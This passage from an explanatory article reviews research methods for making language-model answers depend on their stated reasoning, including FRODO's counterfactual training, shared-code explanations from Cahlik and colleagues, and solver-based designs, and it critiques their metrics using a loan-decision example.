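A lender could combine this approach with the scoring formula by having the model score each argument in a prompt that leaves out the postcode. The model might still word an argument more harshly after seeing the postcode, but it would have fewer opportunities to use that information.

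### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, use training instead. Their method, FRODO, has two small models. The first learns through DPO to write correct reasoning, and the second learns to answer the question from that reasoning. The second model's training has three parts:

1. Given the correct reasoning, it learns to give the correct answer.
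2. Given counterfactual reasoning, which supports a different answer, it learns to give that answer.
3. It incurs a penalty unless it scores the correct answer higher with the correct reasoning than with the counterfactual reasoning, by a set margin.

(The printed formula for the third part would reward the opposite, which is probably a sign error.)

The most important training examples here are those that pair the same question with different reasoning and a different answer. A model that sees only correct reasoning can learn to ignore it and answer from the question alone, which no longer works when the same question can have different answers.

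To test the result, Paul and colleagues replace the reasoning with reasoning for an altered question and measure how far accuracy falls:

indirect effect = accuracy with the original reasoning − accuracy with the replacement

On StrategyQA, the indirect effect for a 3-billion-parameter model was 39.9 points after training with FRODO, compared with 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical quantities, it was 31.2 with FRODO and 29.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are modest for a method that trains on counterfactual reasoning and is then tested on it.

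The score is also hard to interpret, because a high score may mean that a model follows whatever it reads. In one example, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the replacement reasoning explains why Poseidon is similar to Neptune. A careful reader would still answer "no" about Vulcan, but the test would count that answer as ignoring the reasoning. Similarly, GPT-4 had a lower indirect effect than ChatGPT on maths problems (21.0 compared with 56.3) because it often continued with correct steps after being given incorrect replacements.

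The score can also rise because a model does better with good reasoning, even if it handles bad reasoning the same way as before. This may have happened on StrategyQA, where FRODO raised the same model's ordinary accuracy from 65.1% to 82.1%. Paul and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't evaluate the model's internal reasoning.

### One reasoning sequence for the answer and the explanation

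A lender may not want to show applicants the raw reasoning. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) have a model first write its reasoning as a short code, such as "1,0,0,0,1". The model then writes the answer and a readable explanation in separate requests. Each request includes the code but not the other's output, so the model can't see the answer and invent an explanation to fit it.

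They fine-tuned five models to imitate simple classifiers, including a made-up decision tree for mortgage applications and a more complicated tree that uses only numbers. They then measured how often the answer and the explanation gave the same verdict. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Shared reasoning | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Answer and explanation agree |
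|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | No | 81–86.5% | 93.5–99% | 82–87.5% |
| Mortgages | Yes | 97–100% | 97–100% | 100% |
| Number tree | No | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Number tree | Yes | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |

("Correct" here means that the text ends with the right verdict.)

On the number tree, shared reasoning made the explanations less accurate. Without it, the models explained almost every case correctly but got about half of the answers wrong, so many explanations described a decision that the model hadn't made. With shared reasoning, wrong answers came with explanations that contained the same mistakes. These explanations were more faithful, although they would have failed a test of correctness.

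To check whether the models used the shared reasoning, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped digits in the codes written by one model, Llama 3 8B. Almost all the changes carried over to the explanations and answers. This is better evidence than agreement alone, but the last digit of the code is the verdict itself, so the model could copy that digit into the answer and turn the other digits into reasons that had no effect on the answer. A better test would be to flip an early digit, have the model rewrite the rest of the code, and see whether the verdict changes.

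The models also learned from thousands of examples in which a known decision tree supplied the correct reasons. A lender that doesn't know how its model makes decisions has no such examples. Cahlik and colleagues leave more general tasks to future work.

### What these designs cost and what they can't express

Solvers improve accuracy on arithmetic and other problems with precise rules. On StrategyQA, however, Lyu and colleagues' method scored 63.0%, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary chain of thought, and voting widened the gap (65.2% compared with 79.8%). Of the method's errors on questions that the chain of thought got right, 29% were syntax mistakes in Datalog, a rarely used programming language. Newer models might make fewer of these. Lyu and colleagues also point out that the hard part of many StrategyQA questions is recalling the relevant facts, which a solver can't help with.

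In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests, answering sub-questions in separate prompts lowered accuracy by about 4 points, partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. A lender could have the same problem if it asked "Is this debt too high?" in a prompt that left out the applicant's income.

Some decisions also don't fit these designs. If a lender wants to know whether an applicant's letter about her missed payments is sincere, the model could write "sincere = True" and the solver would process it correctly, but the model would have made the only difficult judgement when it wrote that line. The same is true of grading an essay or deciding whether a joke is offensive.

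The argument formula can override absolute rules. Suppose a lender never lends to anyone under 18, and the model gives the objection "The applicant is under 18" the maximum score of 1. If the claim "We should grant this loan" starts at 0.9 and the arguments for it also score 0.9, its strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81, so the formula would approve the loan. It would refuse the loan if the claim started at a neutral score. The lender could also check the applicant's age before using the formula, but would have to know in advance which rules allow no exceptions.
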